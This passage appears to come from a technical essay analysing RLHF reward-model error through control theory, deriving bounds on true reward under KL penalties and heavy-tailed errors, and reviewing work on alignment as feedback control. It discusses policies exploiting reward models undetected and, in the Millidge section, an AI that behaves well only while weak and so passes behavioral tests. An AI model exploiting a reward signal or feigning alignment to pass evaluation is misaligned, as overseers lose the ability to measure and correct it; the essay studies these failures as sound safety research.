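The problem is plainest in a thermostat that adjusts its current heating instead of computing it afresh each hour. At each step it changes the temperature by a fraction k of the measured shortfall:

y(t+1) = y(t) + k · (target − y(t) − b),

where b is a constant sensor bias. Subtracting target − b from both sides gives

y(t+1) − (target − b) = (1 − k) · (y(t) − (target − b)).

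The distance from target − b is therefore multiplied by |1 − k| at every step, so the loop converges for every k between 0 and 2. With a target of 20 degrees, a bias of 3 and k = 0.5, a room that starts at 20 cools to 18.5, 17.75 and then 17.38, and settles at 17.

This loop tolerates large changes in its plant. The radiator's strength is part of k, and the loop has a gain margin of 4, so a radiator three times as strong as expected would still bring the room to 17. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops by 2 degrees, the loop restores all 2. In other words, S is 0 and T is 1 for constant signals. Fast sensor errors have little effect. An error that alternates between +3 and −3 degrees moves the room by 1 degree either way at k = 0.5, and by 0.16 degrees at k = 0.1. But no choice of k reduces the effect of a constant bias, so the room stays 3 degrees off.

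Gradient ascent, which moves a policy in the direction that raises its objective fastest, follows the same recursion when the reward error is linear. Let z be the typical length of the policy's answers in some convenient unit, with z = 0 for the reference policy. Suppose that the mean true reward is −½(z − 1)², so that slightly longer answers are best, and that the reward model likes length and adds an error of b · z. The slope of the proxy reward is then (1 − z) + b, and each training step is

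z ← z + k · (1 + b − z).

This is the thermostat with a target of 1 and a sensor bias of −b. It converges to 1 + b for every k between 0 and 2. The table shows a run with b = 2 and k = 0.25.

| Step | Length z | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.47 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.58 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 3.55 | −0.55 |
| 8 | 2.70 | 3.95 | −1.44 |
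| At rest | 3.00 | 4.00 | −2.00 |

The two rewards follow the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, and the run would pass any stability test. Only the slope of the reward error appears in the recursion, so a constant error does no harm.

A given slope b does more harm when true reward falls more gently from its maximum. If the true reward is −(c/2)(z − 1)², the policy settles at b/c above the best length and loses b²/(2c) in true reward, so halving c doubles the loss. A constant bias therefore does the most harm for qualities that people care about only mildly, because the true reward does little to counteract it.

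The KL penalty fits into the same formula. If lengths are normally distributed around z with variance 1, the KL divergence from the reference is z²/2, and the penalized policy comes to rest at

z = T · (1 + b) + S · z_ref, where T = 1/(1 + β) and S = β/(1 + β).

The penalty shrinks the response to the bias and the response to the true optimum by the same factor, since both reach the optimizer through the same slope. At β = 2 and b = 2, the policy happens to stop at z = 1, the best length. With the same β, it would stop at 1/3 with no bias and at 3 with b = 8. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty changed how far the policy moved but not how good it was at a given distance.

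*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) also places the failure in the sensor. The reward and KL curves that developers usually watch look normal, so the fault goes unnoticed until someone evaluates the policy with a measure from outside the loop.

None of this depends on the loop being linear. Training responds only to the proxy reward. In the medical example, the reward model gives response C a score of 2, but its true reward could be 2 if the response is right or −1 if it is wrong. The policy at β = 0.25 is the same in both cases, but its mean true reward is 1.85 if C is right and −0.71 if C is wrong. Analyzing the optimizer alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a bound also needs a limit on the reward error from another source.

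### The case for an uncertain plant

That last requirement also makes the plant reading appealing, because robust control is a theory of what follows from such limits. The optimizer acts on a system that includes the reward model. It sends in responses and gets back scores, and how those scores relate to what people want is uncertain. Liu and colleagues take this view when they write the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown error and describe reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model.

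A designer can then hedge. Instead of maximizing one reward, the designer picks the policy with the best worst case over an uncertainty set U:

maximize over π the minimum over r in U of E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Suppose the designer in the medical example trusts the scores of A and B but suspects that C could be worth anything from −1 to 2. The worst case is always −1, so the policy trains as though C were worth −1. At β = 0.5 it puts 0.87 of its probability on B and almost none on C, and its mean true reward is 0.87, compared with 0.09 when trained on the proxy at the same β. The KL penalty is itself a worst-case hedge against a particular set of reward errors.

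Treating reward-model error as an uncertain plant can therefore produce a bound on true reward, which the stability argument could not. Even with a biased thermostat, if the bias is at most 3 degrees, the room ends within 3 degrees of its target. But the bound comes from the assumed uncertainty set, and feedback adds nothing to it. If the designer had assumed that C was worth between 1.5 and 2.5, the guarantee would have been just as rigorous but would not have covered C's true value. In ordinary robust control, the engineer can be vague about the plant because the sensor measures what the plant actually did, but the optimizer has no such measurement of true reward.

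I would not treat reward-model error as only plant uncertainty or only sensor error for the whole process, because the reward model's role changes when a round ends. During a round, it is the only instrument, so its errors act as sensor errors. After the round, labelers judge the new policy's responses and become the sensor. The reward model is then the controller's imperfect model of their preferences, which their judgments can correct, and the errors that remain are the labelers' own.

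Suppose that in the length example, 1.5 of the bias of 2 came from a poorly fitted reward model and 0.5 from labelers who like long answers. If the rounds converge, perfect retraining would bring the policy from z = 3 back to z = 1.5 and raise its true reward from −2 to −0.125. Further rounds would not improve on that. Wolf and colleagues found that fresh labels repaired much of the damage, but their experiments measured only the correctable part of the error because their gold model was right by definition.

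### Alignment as feedback control

The most ambitious case for the control view concerns a longer loop than preference optimization. In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025), Beren Millidge considers recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build their successors. Millidge argues that much writing on alignment treats this as a matter of getting the first system's values exactly right and hoping they survive. Millidge compares that to sending a rocket to Mars by choosing a perfect launch angle. Turbulence and uneven thrust would ruin any such plan, so rockets reach Mars by measuring their course and correcting it on the way.

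Millidge claims that feedback makes the outcome less sensitive to the starting point, tolerates a crude model of the system, and works with a controller that can be far simpler than what it controls. To use it, developers need sensors, such as behavioral evaluations and tools for inspecting a network's internals, and reliable ways to correct a model, such as further fine-tuning. They also need a target they can define mathematically and short delays. Millidge thinks short delays are easier to arrange here than in physical systems, because developers can pause after each round and run their tests.

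Commenters on the post objected mainly to the sensors and the target. One wrote that nobody has a clear target for alignment or a reliable way to tell how far a model is from it, and that "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them". This commenter added that with a good measurement, developers could follow its gradient and would not need control theory. Another objected that nobody knows the "physics" of self-improvement, which leaves control theory as "a framework at best". A third thought that Millidge had misread the pessimists. In this commenter's view, they fear that the first system already has the wrong goals and cooperates only because it is weak, rather than that small deviations will grow from one system to the next.

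The point about feedback quality is the S + T = 1 argument in words, and I think it succeeds. Millidge notes that a controller can remove persistent deviations caused by systematic modeling error if it acts on the accumulated error. The adjusting thermostat did this for the window and the misjudged radiator, but it kept all of the sensor's bias. The third commenter's worry has the same form. A system that behaves well only while it is weak would pass behavioral tests, so the loop would have nothing to correct.

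Control theory would still be useful even with a good measurement. Labels are expensive and arrive only once per round, after thousands of training steps, and even a loop with an unbiased sensor can overshoot or oscillate when its measurements come late. Millidge's program is therefore useful for handling drift and delay. For exploitation, it shifts the problem to building adequate sensors, which Millidge accepts would probably take significant advances in interpretability.

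### Optimal control from an estimate

Control engineers faced a related problem decades ago, when they began putting estimators inside the loop. A linear-quadratic regulator controls a linear plant by minimizing a sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. If it measures the plant's full state, meaning every variable that determines what the plant does next, its stability margins are guaranteed, so the loop stays stable when the controller's gain is multiplied by any number above one half.

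Engineers can seldom measure the full state, so they usually add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements using a model of the plant. They then give the estimate to the same regulator. The combination is known as an LQG regulator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed by counterexample that it has no guaranteed margin, even though the filter is the best estimator for that model and the regulator is the best controller for it.

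The counterexample has two state variables and one measurement. Doyle lets the plant's true gain be m times the gain in the filter's model and shows that the loop is unstable once m exceeds

1 + 1/(d · f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + s).

Here q is the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and s is the strength of the disturbances the filter is designed for. When q and s are close to zero, d and f are both 4, and the loop tolerates a gain error of 6.25 percent. When q and s are both 60, d and f are both 10, and the tolerance falls to 1 percent. Increasing q and s further can make the tolerance arbitrarily small.

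A reward model is also an estimator inside a loop, and the optimizer treats its output as the true reward. Doyle's theorem does not apply to language models because they are not linear, and it concerns stability, not lasting bias. Still, it gives reason to doubt that combining the best available reward model with the best available optimizer guarantees robustness. The margin in the counterexample also shrinks as the penalty on control effort falls, and a low KL weight similarly reduces the penalty on moving away from the reference policy.

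Plant error and sensor error are also hard to separate in the counterexample. Its measurements are noisy but unbiased, and the only error is in the plant's gain. That error causes harm because the filter uses a wrong model to process good measurements. Something similar happens when a reward model fitted to the old policy's responses scores the new policy's. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design separately and trying to design the filter for more noise than the plant really has, which gives up some optimality for robustness.

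### What the surveys contain

A control-theoretic bound on true reward under preference optimization should appear in recent surveys of control and language models if one exists. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) gives RLHF one paragraph. It treats the language model as the plant and the reward model as the source of the feedback signal, which is the sensor reading, but proves nothing about the resulting loop. The theorems it reviews are about other topics, such as which functions a deep network can approximate and why the internal representations of different words converge as a transformer gets deeper.

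Work on filters that act while a trained model generates text comes closest to a safety guarantee. These filters use control barrier functions, which certify that a system never leaves a permitted region. In one result, a classifier that scores text for toxicity defines such a function for almost every choice of the model's weights, under mild technical assumptions. The certificate applies only to the classifier's score. Here too, the guarantee does not cover sensor error, because toxic text that the classifier wrongly rates as harmless stays inside the permitted region.

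*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) also describes RLHF as a control loop, with human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. But its part on controlling language models covers editing a model's weights, changing its internal activations, and prompting, and does not analyze preference fine-tuning. One method it covers, LiSeCo, provably moves activations into a region that a trained probe classifies as safe, but its effectiveness depends on that probe and on representative training data. Nosrati and colleagues judge that control with hard constraints and verifiable guarantees "remains largely unrealized", and that training methods such as RLHF cannot guarantee safe behavior once a model is in use. Neither survey contains a bound on true reward.

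Individual papers have the same gap. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that popular steering methods amount to proportional controllers, like the one that adjusted β in early RLHF. The paper adds terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and connects the result to classical stability guarantees. The feedback signal is a steering vector, a direction in the network's activations that represents the desired behavior, and the method does not change the model's weights.

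In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) do study fine-tuning. They treat PPO as a feedback loop with three signals (the reward, the KL divergence, and the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response) and count collapse caused by reward-model error as an instability of that loop. Their safeguards rescale rewards and clip them at three standard deviations, skip batches whose average ratio exceeds 5, and restore the previous weights when a parameter becomes infinite or NaN. They tested these safeguards on 15 model-dataset combinations, using models with 70 to 410 million parameters.

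Although all 15 runs converged, the policies beat their supervised starting points only where the starting model was already fluent and the reward model was informative. The safeguards worked as controllers by keeping the loop from diverging. But a policy that exploits the reward model smoothly would never trigger the rollback, because all of its parameters stay finite. Clipping limits how much one extremely high score can change the policy, but it does not correct a modest error that favors the same kind of answer in every batch.

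Statisticians working on RLHF have not closed the gap either. Liu and colleagues say two of the most important open problems in their field are determining when optimizing a proxy remains safe and how errors in the reward model grow as the policy trains against it.

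## Which reward errors does the KL penalty guard against?

In robust control, the KL penalty can be interpreted as protection against an imagined opponent who tampers with the rewards, and this interpretation comes with a formula. The usual explanation is that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but a developer can't tell from this how much true reward a given β protects, or against which errors.

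### A lower bound on true reward

Take a single prompt, and let e be the reward error, the proxy reward minus the true reward. The first section found the best policy from an identity: the mean reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals β log Z minus another KL term, which is never negative. The identity holds for any function of the response, so the error can take the reward's place. Z then becomes the average of exp(e/β) over the reference policy's responses, and leaving out the other KL term gives

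E_π[e] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · log E_ref[exp(e/β)],

where E_π averages over responses from the policy and E_ref over responses from the reference. This is one form of the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula, a standard result in probability. Since the true reward is the proxy reward minus the error,

E_π[true] ≥ E_π[proxy] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β · log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the training objective, which developers can estimate. The last term, the error charge, depends only on how the error is distributed under the reference policy, before any tuning. The inequality holds for every policy, including one that a poor optimizer finds.

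In the medical example, the error is 0 for A and B and 3 for C.

| β | Training objective | Error charge | Guaranteed mean true reward | Actual mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.53 | −0.59 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 2.25 | −0.96 | −0.71 |

The guarantee holds in every row, and at β = 0.25 it is much closer to the actual value than the bound of −1.72 from Pinsker's inequality. But it never exceeds 0.40, the reference policy's mean true reward, so it doesn't ensure an improvement in any row, although the policies at β = 2 and β = 1 do improve slightly.

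A response adds to the error charge mainly when the reward model overrates it by more than β · log(1/p), where p is the response's probability under the reference. If the error E is well above that threshold, the response alone adds about E − β · log(1/p) to the charge. For C, log(1/p) is 3.0, so at β = 0.25 the threshold is 0.75 and the charge is 2.25.

Rarer responses get a larger allowance, but developers are also less likely to see them. Suppose a reward model overrates a response by 3, and the reference policy produces that response once in a million samples. At β = 0.1 the allowance is 1.4, so the error lowers the guaranteed reward by 1.6. A developer who checked 10,000 responses from the reference policy would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

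### The opponent behind the penalty

Economists developed this kind of insurance from earlier work in engineering. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, study a decision maker who has a single model and doubts it. The decision maker surrounds the model with a cloud of others that would be hard to tell apart from it with finite data, and imagines a malevolent opponent who picks the worst of them. In one version of the game, the opponent pays a price θ for each nat of KL divergence between the chosen model and the original:

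maximize over plans the minimum over models q of E_q[utility] + θ · KL(q ‖ original model).

Another version replaces the penalty on the opponent with a fixed limit in nats. Hansen and colleagues show that θ is the Lagrange multiplier on that limit, so the limit can be restated as a penalty.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent) derives the opponent's best move against a decision maker who doubts a prior distribution. The opponent multiplies each probability by exp(−utility/θ) and rescales, which leaves the decision maker with −θ · log E[exp(−utility/θ)]. The solution to preference optimization has the same form with the sign reversed. The idea goes back to Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981), who showed that a risk-averse engineer and an engineer who plays this game choose the same control law. Doyle showed that ordinary LQG regulators have no guaranteed stability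 margin, and *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) reviews how to design LQG regulators against a set of models limited by KL divergence.

In preference optimization the roles are swapped, since the policy pays for KL divergence and the opponent changes rewards instead of probabilities. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that a policy trained with a penalty of this general kind is also optimal, with no penalty, for a reward that an adversary has chosen. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, then worked out which rewards the adversary may choose. For any policy,

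E_π[proxy] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = minimum over Δ of E_π[proxy − Δ], subject to E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1,

where Δ is the amount that the adversary subtracts from each response's reward. The worst case is

Δ(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The adversary thus lowers the reward of every response that tuning has made more likely and raises the reward of every response made less likely. The average of this Δ under the policy equals the penalty, β · KL.

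At the optimal policy, the adversary's changes make all responses equally good. For β = 0.5 in the medical example, the adversary raises A by 0.94, lowers B by 0.06 and lowers C by 1.06, so that each is worth 0.94. Brekelmans and colleagues show the same balance in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A heavier penalty protects the agent from a stronger adversary but lowers the agent's expected value.

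The reward model overrates C by 3, nearly three times the 1.06 that the adversary subtracts. The constraint on Δ depends only on β and the reference policy, so replacing a good reward model with a bad one leaves the protected set unchanged, even though the bad one's larger errors require more protection.

Because the exponential is convex, the constraint E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1 forces the average of Δ under the reference to be zero or negative. An error that averages zero under the reference but is not zero everywhere always violates the constraint, however small it is. Zero is the natural average to assume, since comparisons determine reward only up to a constant for each prompt. With such an error, the training objective alone is not a lower bound on true reward, and a developer also has to subtract the error charge.

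Hansen and Sargent tie the size of the set to evidence by including models that the data could not easily rule out. Developers who choose β by trying several values have no such link. One remedy is a separate adversary for the reward model's uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes an adversary that tilts the distribution of scores a response might deserve toward low values, incurring a fixed penalty per nat. This penalty and the KL weight play distinct roles, although the paper sets them equal for simplicity. If the uncertainty is normal with standard deviation u, the adversary lowers the score by u² divided by twice the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, a score of 2 with u = 1.5 drops to −0.25, while a score of 1 with u = 0.2 drops only to 0.96. This adversary lowers scores where they are doubtful, whereas the one behind the KL penalty lowers them wherever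 the policy has moved. Developers would still need a trustworthy estimate of u, for instance from the disagreement among several reward models.

### What an error of known size can cost

The error charge needs the whole distribution of the error, but an upper limit on its spread is enough for a simpler bound. Call an error sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number λ,

log E_ref[exp(λ · (e − mean of e))] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

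A normally distributed error satisfies this with σ equal to its standard deviation. The variational formula holds with any positive number in place of β, not only the KL weight used in training. Writing 1/λ for that number, the rise in the average error is at most KL/λ + λσ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ σ · √(2 · KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this inequality for the reward, and it applies equally to the error. Tuning therefore raises true reward by at least the rise in proxy reward minus σ√(2 · KL). The possible shortfall is σ at half a nat, 4.5σ at 10 nats, and 20σ at 200 nats, where the gold scores of Wolf and colleagues collapsed.

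If developers know only that the error lies within a range of width R, then σ is at most R/2, and substituting R/2 for σ gives Pinsker's inequality. The new bound improves on Pinsker's to the extent that most errors are much smaller than the range. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the same steps to bound the KL weight β. If rewards have scale σ, the penalized objective can exceed the reference policy's mean reward by at most σ²/(2β). If that mean is negative, say −m, then any β above σ²/(2m) keeps the objective below zero for every policy.

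The standard deviation of the error can be too small to use as σ. In the medical example it is 0.65 under the reference policy. At β = 0.25 the KL divergence is 2.25 nats, so using 0.65 in the formula gives a limit of 1.39 on the rise in average error, but the actual rise is 2.42. The smallest σ that satisfies the definition is 1.17, which gives a limit of 2.49, just above the actual rise. The standard deviation is too small because the error is lopsided, with many zeros and a rare large value, and tuning makes the large value more common. Mroueh allows for somewhat heavier tails by adding a term proportional to the KL divergence, but the bound does not cover tails heavier than that.

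### A certificate for one round

Suppose that the reference is refreshed each round and that the proxy reward is normally distributed under the current policy, with standard deviation s. Multiplying each probability by exp(proxy/β) then shifts the proxy reward up by s²/β without changing its spread, and the shift costs s²/(2β²) nats. The proxy gain is therefore s√(2 · KL). Subtracting the largest possible rise in error gives

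true gain ≥ (s − σ) · √(2 · KL).

If s is 1 and σ is 0.6, a round with a KL divergence of half a nat raises the proxy reward by 1 and the true reward by at least 0.4. The guaranteed gain is positive whenever s exceeds σ, whatever the KL weight β. The weight only sets how far the policy moves, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and therefore how much the true reward can rise or fall.

For small steps, the result doesn't require normal distributions. As β falls and the update strength η = 1/β grows, the mean true reward of the exact solution changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and true reward under the policy reached so far. This covariance equals the proxy reward's variance, s², minus the covariance of proxy reward and error. The subtracted term is at most s times the error's standard deviation, so if that standard deviation is less than s, a little more optimization must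 increase the mean true reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the corresponding formula for steps of any size. The gain in mean true reward is the covariance, under the starting policy, between the true reward and the factor by which tuning multiplies each response's probability.

Comparing s with σ is conservative because, like the small-gain theorem, it uses only sizes. In the earlier case of independent noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of the proxy gain is real, but s is 1.41σ, so the certificate guarantees only 29 percent of the proxy gain. The comparison can also reject a harmless reward model. If each score is the average true reward of all responses with that score, the true gain equals the proxy gain. Yet when such a model explains only a third of the variance in true reward, the error has a standard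 deviation 1.41 times that of the proxy, and the certificate guarantees nothing.

In the medical example, the standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.59 for the proxy reward and 0.65 for the error. A developer who required the proxy reward to vary more than the error would not have started the first of the eight refreshed-reference rounds at β = 2. That round raises the true reward by 0.04. But the error also varies more than the proxy reward at the start of every later round, and the true reward ends at −0.71 after all eight.

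Splitting training into rounds doesn't by itself improve the guarantee. With s = 1 and σ = 0.6 throughout, eight rounds of half a nat take the policy 32 nats from its starting point and guarantee a total gain of 3.2, the same as a single round of 32 nats. Rounds help because developers can measure σ again before each one, on responses from the policy they are about to tune. If σ has grown past s by the fifth round, they can find out before training it. Restarting every round from the supervised model, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, gives up this advantage, because the certificate then has to cover the whole distance from that model in one step, using errors measured on its responses.

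Measuring σ takes more than the usual preference data, since one label on a pair shows which response won but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in true reward can be estimated from repeated labels on the same pair. If 80 of 100 people prefer one response, the difference is about 1.4, with a standard error of 0.25. Comparing this with the difference in proxy scores gives the error on that pair, up to noise. For two independently sampled responses, the variance of that error is 2σ² if the error is normal. A few hundred pairs, which would need tens of thousands of labels, would show the typical error well enough, but no practical number would rule out a rare large error.

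### What a falling gold score implies

If s stayed above σ, the guaranteed gain would keep growing with KL divergence. In experiments, gold scores rise and then fall, sometimes below their starting value, so at least one of the certificate's assumptions must fail. Either the error varies more than developers assumed among the responses that tuning favors, or the optimizer increases KL divergence without the expected proxy gain.

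If an optimizer follows the exact solution, any fall in true reward must come from the error in the proxy reward. By the covariance argument, true reward can fall only where the error's standard deviation under the current policy exceeds the proxy's. In the medical example, true reward is already falling at β = 1, where the standard deviation is 1.14 for the error and 0.64 for the proxy. The two were almost equal before tuning, but tuning has made C more common, which increases the variation in the error far more than the variation in the proxy.

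Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem has a proxy gain of β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the policy and the reference, one in each direction. They present this as disproving the older rule that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, though the two formulas agree for a normally distributed proxy. They could estimate both the gain and the KL divergence from the starting model's own responses, which let them plot the best possible curve of gain against KL divergence before any tuning and see how close real algorithms came.

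They tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarizing Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model on answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n sampling, with n up to 10,000, stayed close to the best curve throughout. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response against others for the same prompt, fell well below it at every KL divergence tested, even though the comparison used the best run from an extensive search over settings.

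A less efficient optimizer needs a more accurate reward model. If it obtains only a fraction f of the best possible proxy gain, the guarantee becomes (f · s − σ)√(2 · KL), which is positive only if σ is below f · s. If the tenfold difference in KL divergence that Lambert reports between reinforcement learning and best-of-n holds for the same proxy gain, f is about 0.32, and an error with σ = 0.4s would be too large for the guarantee to hold.

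Wasted KL divergence cannot be the only cause, however. Gao and colleagues also saw the gold score fall under best-of-n, which wastes hardly any, so there the fall must come mostly from large errors among the highest-scoring responses. With PPO the two causes are harder to separate. When the gold score drops below its starting value at 200 nats, the inequality implies only that σ exceeds a twentieth of the proxy gain. If the proxy had gained 4 units, σ could be as low as 0.2. At that distance the bound is therefore too loose to rule out a collapse like the one Wolf and colleagues observed, even if the reward model was quite accurate on the starting policy's responses.

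Mroueh attributes the fall in gold reward to a proxy that increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and proves an upper bound on the gain in gold reward, which is tighter under this assumption. But the bound limits only how much a policy can improve, not how much it can lose. In the medical example at β = 0.5, the bound allows a gain of up to 0.67, but the policy loses 0.31.

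### Small changes and sudden jumps

The KL penalty also limits how much the optimal policy changes when the reward model changes slightly. If retraining changes no score by more than ε, each factor exp(proxy/β) changes by at most a factor of exp(ε/β), and so does their average Z. The log-probability of every response therefore changes by at most 2ε/β. For example, changing scores by up to 0.1 can multiply a response's probability by at most 1.22 when β = 1, and by at most 7.4 when β = 0.1.

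Without a penalty, there is no such limit. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) models text generation as a sequence of choices and shows that the value of each choice varies smoothly with the reward, while the best choice can switch abruptly. If two choices tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the unique best. A policy that had divided its probability equally among m tied choices then moves all of it to one, which shifts (m − 1)/m of the probability.

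Suppose the reward model in the medical example scored B and C equally, at 2. With no penalty, raising one of these scores by 0.001 would determine whether the policy always gives B (true reward 1) or always gives C (true reward −1). At β = 0.5, the same change would shift each log-probability by at most 0.004. Xu uses such ties to explain why a small formatting bonus or length penalty can abruptly change a model's style. Exact ties are rare among real scores, but near-ties have the same effect when the change in reward is larger than the gap between the scores.

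Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random, restores continuity. If rewards change by at most ε and the bonus has weight α, the share of probability that moves is at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount on later rewards. This guarantee is weak for text because γ is usually close to 1, and the bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Treating a whole response as one choice avoids this problem by setting γ to 0. The result also applies to the KL penalty, with α = β, because the reference policy only adds a fixed amount to each reward. However, Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary implied by an entropy bonus can only raise rewards, so the bonus cannot replace the KL penalty as protection against responses that are worse than they seem.

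Continuity in this sense still allows very abrupt behavior. At the KL weight of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, a change of 0.01 in the scores could in principle move a log-probability by 200, and no practical test would distinguish that from a jump. The limit also depends on the largest change to any score, which developers cannot check. If they knew that the error never exceeded ε on any response, they would hardly need the penalty, because the true gain from tuning could never fall more than 2ε short of the proxy gain.

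A tighter bound exists for errors that are small on average. It compares the tuned policy with the ideal one, which the same procedure would produce from the true reward. Measured by true reward minus β · KL, the tuned policy falls short by at most V/(2β), where V is the largest variance of the error under any policy on the path between the two. Variance scales with the square of the error, so halving every error cuts this limit to a quarter. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a bound of this type, then relies on a coverage assumption to replace the intermediate policy with the reference policy, where developers have data. The medical example shows why that assumption matters. At β = 0.5, the actual shortfall is 0.98, and the largest variance along the path gives a valid limit of 2.19. The variance under the reference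 policy would give 0.43, less than half the actual shortfall.

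## When does the KL guarantee fail?

The error term in the KL lower bound on true reward, β · log E_ref[exp(e/β)], can be infinite. This happens at every β if the probability of large errors shrinks more slowly than exp(e/β) grows, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The bound can also be finite but too low to be useful, because even modest errors do harm if they fall on the worst responses.

### Errors with heavy tails

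A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty does not bound the mean proxy reward if that reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any chosen number and any positive KL limit, some policy has a mean proxy reward above the number and a KL divergence below the limit.

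The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t and moving a total probability of c/t onto responses that score above t. This raises the mean score by at least about c and adds about (c/t) · log(1/P(score above t)) nats of KL divergence. With an exponential tail, the logarithm is proportional to t, so the divergence stays proportional to c, but with a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

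Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1, and the error exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for every t above 1. The table uses c = 1,000. Its last column gives the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²], which is the average squared relative change in a response's probability, with responses drawn from π_ref.

| Threshold | Probability above it, before | Probability above it, after | KL (nats) | χ² |
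|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 2.4 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 0.03 | 10¹² |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00005 | 10¹⁵ |

In every row, the mean error and the proxy reward rise by about 1,500, while the true reward hardly changes. In the second row, only one response in a thousand has changed, so the mean true reward can change by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which the proxy reward is enormous but the model is no better than the original. The term comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

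Training need not end at such a policy. With a fixed β the objective has no maximum, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, possibly along with the true reward. They worry more about a cap on the KL divergence, or a controller that adjusts β to hold it near a target, as early RLHF did. Under a cap, a policy can raise its score by making its exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by exploiting less often or by letting ordinary responses get worse. Once the score is large, letting ordinary responses get worse lowers it less than exploiting less often, so they expect the true reward to drift back to the reference policy's level. The argument is informal, but it shows the weakness of such a controller, which can hold the KL divergence at 0.03 nats while the mean error is 1,500.

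### Light tails are not enough

The KL penalty works if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(true/β) · exp(error/β), up to normalization, and independence separates the two factors. The true reward then has the same distribution as if developers had trained on it directly at the same β, and the error adds KL divergence without changing that distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as β falls to zero.

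They obtain similar results for a cruder optimizer that accepts every response above some proxy score, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of it and again has a t^(−3) tail. Responses that score above 3 have an average true reward of about 1.3. The average falls to 0.3 for scores above 10 and 0.03 for scores above 100, because nearly all scores that high come from a huge error on an ordinary response.

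Even here the average never drops below its starting value of 0, because a better response is always more likely to clear the threshold as long as the error is independent of the true reward. The gold scores that Wolf and colleagues measured fell below their starting value, so if the optimizer selected on the proxy score alone, the errors must have depended on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give the same explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found. In the medical example, no error exceeds 3, so the tail is very light, but the errors depend on the true reward because the only overrated response is also the worst one.

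Weakening the independence assumption is harder than it looks. Kwa and colleagues consider an error that averages zero at every level of true reward. It is normal with variance 4 where the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Very high scores then come only from mediocre responses with large errors, and the average true reward of the selected responses levels off instead of growing. (They give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, but either value makes the point.)

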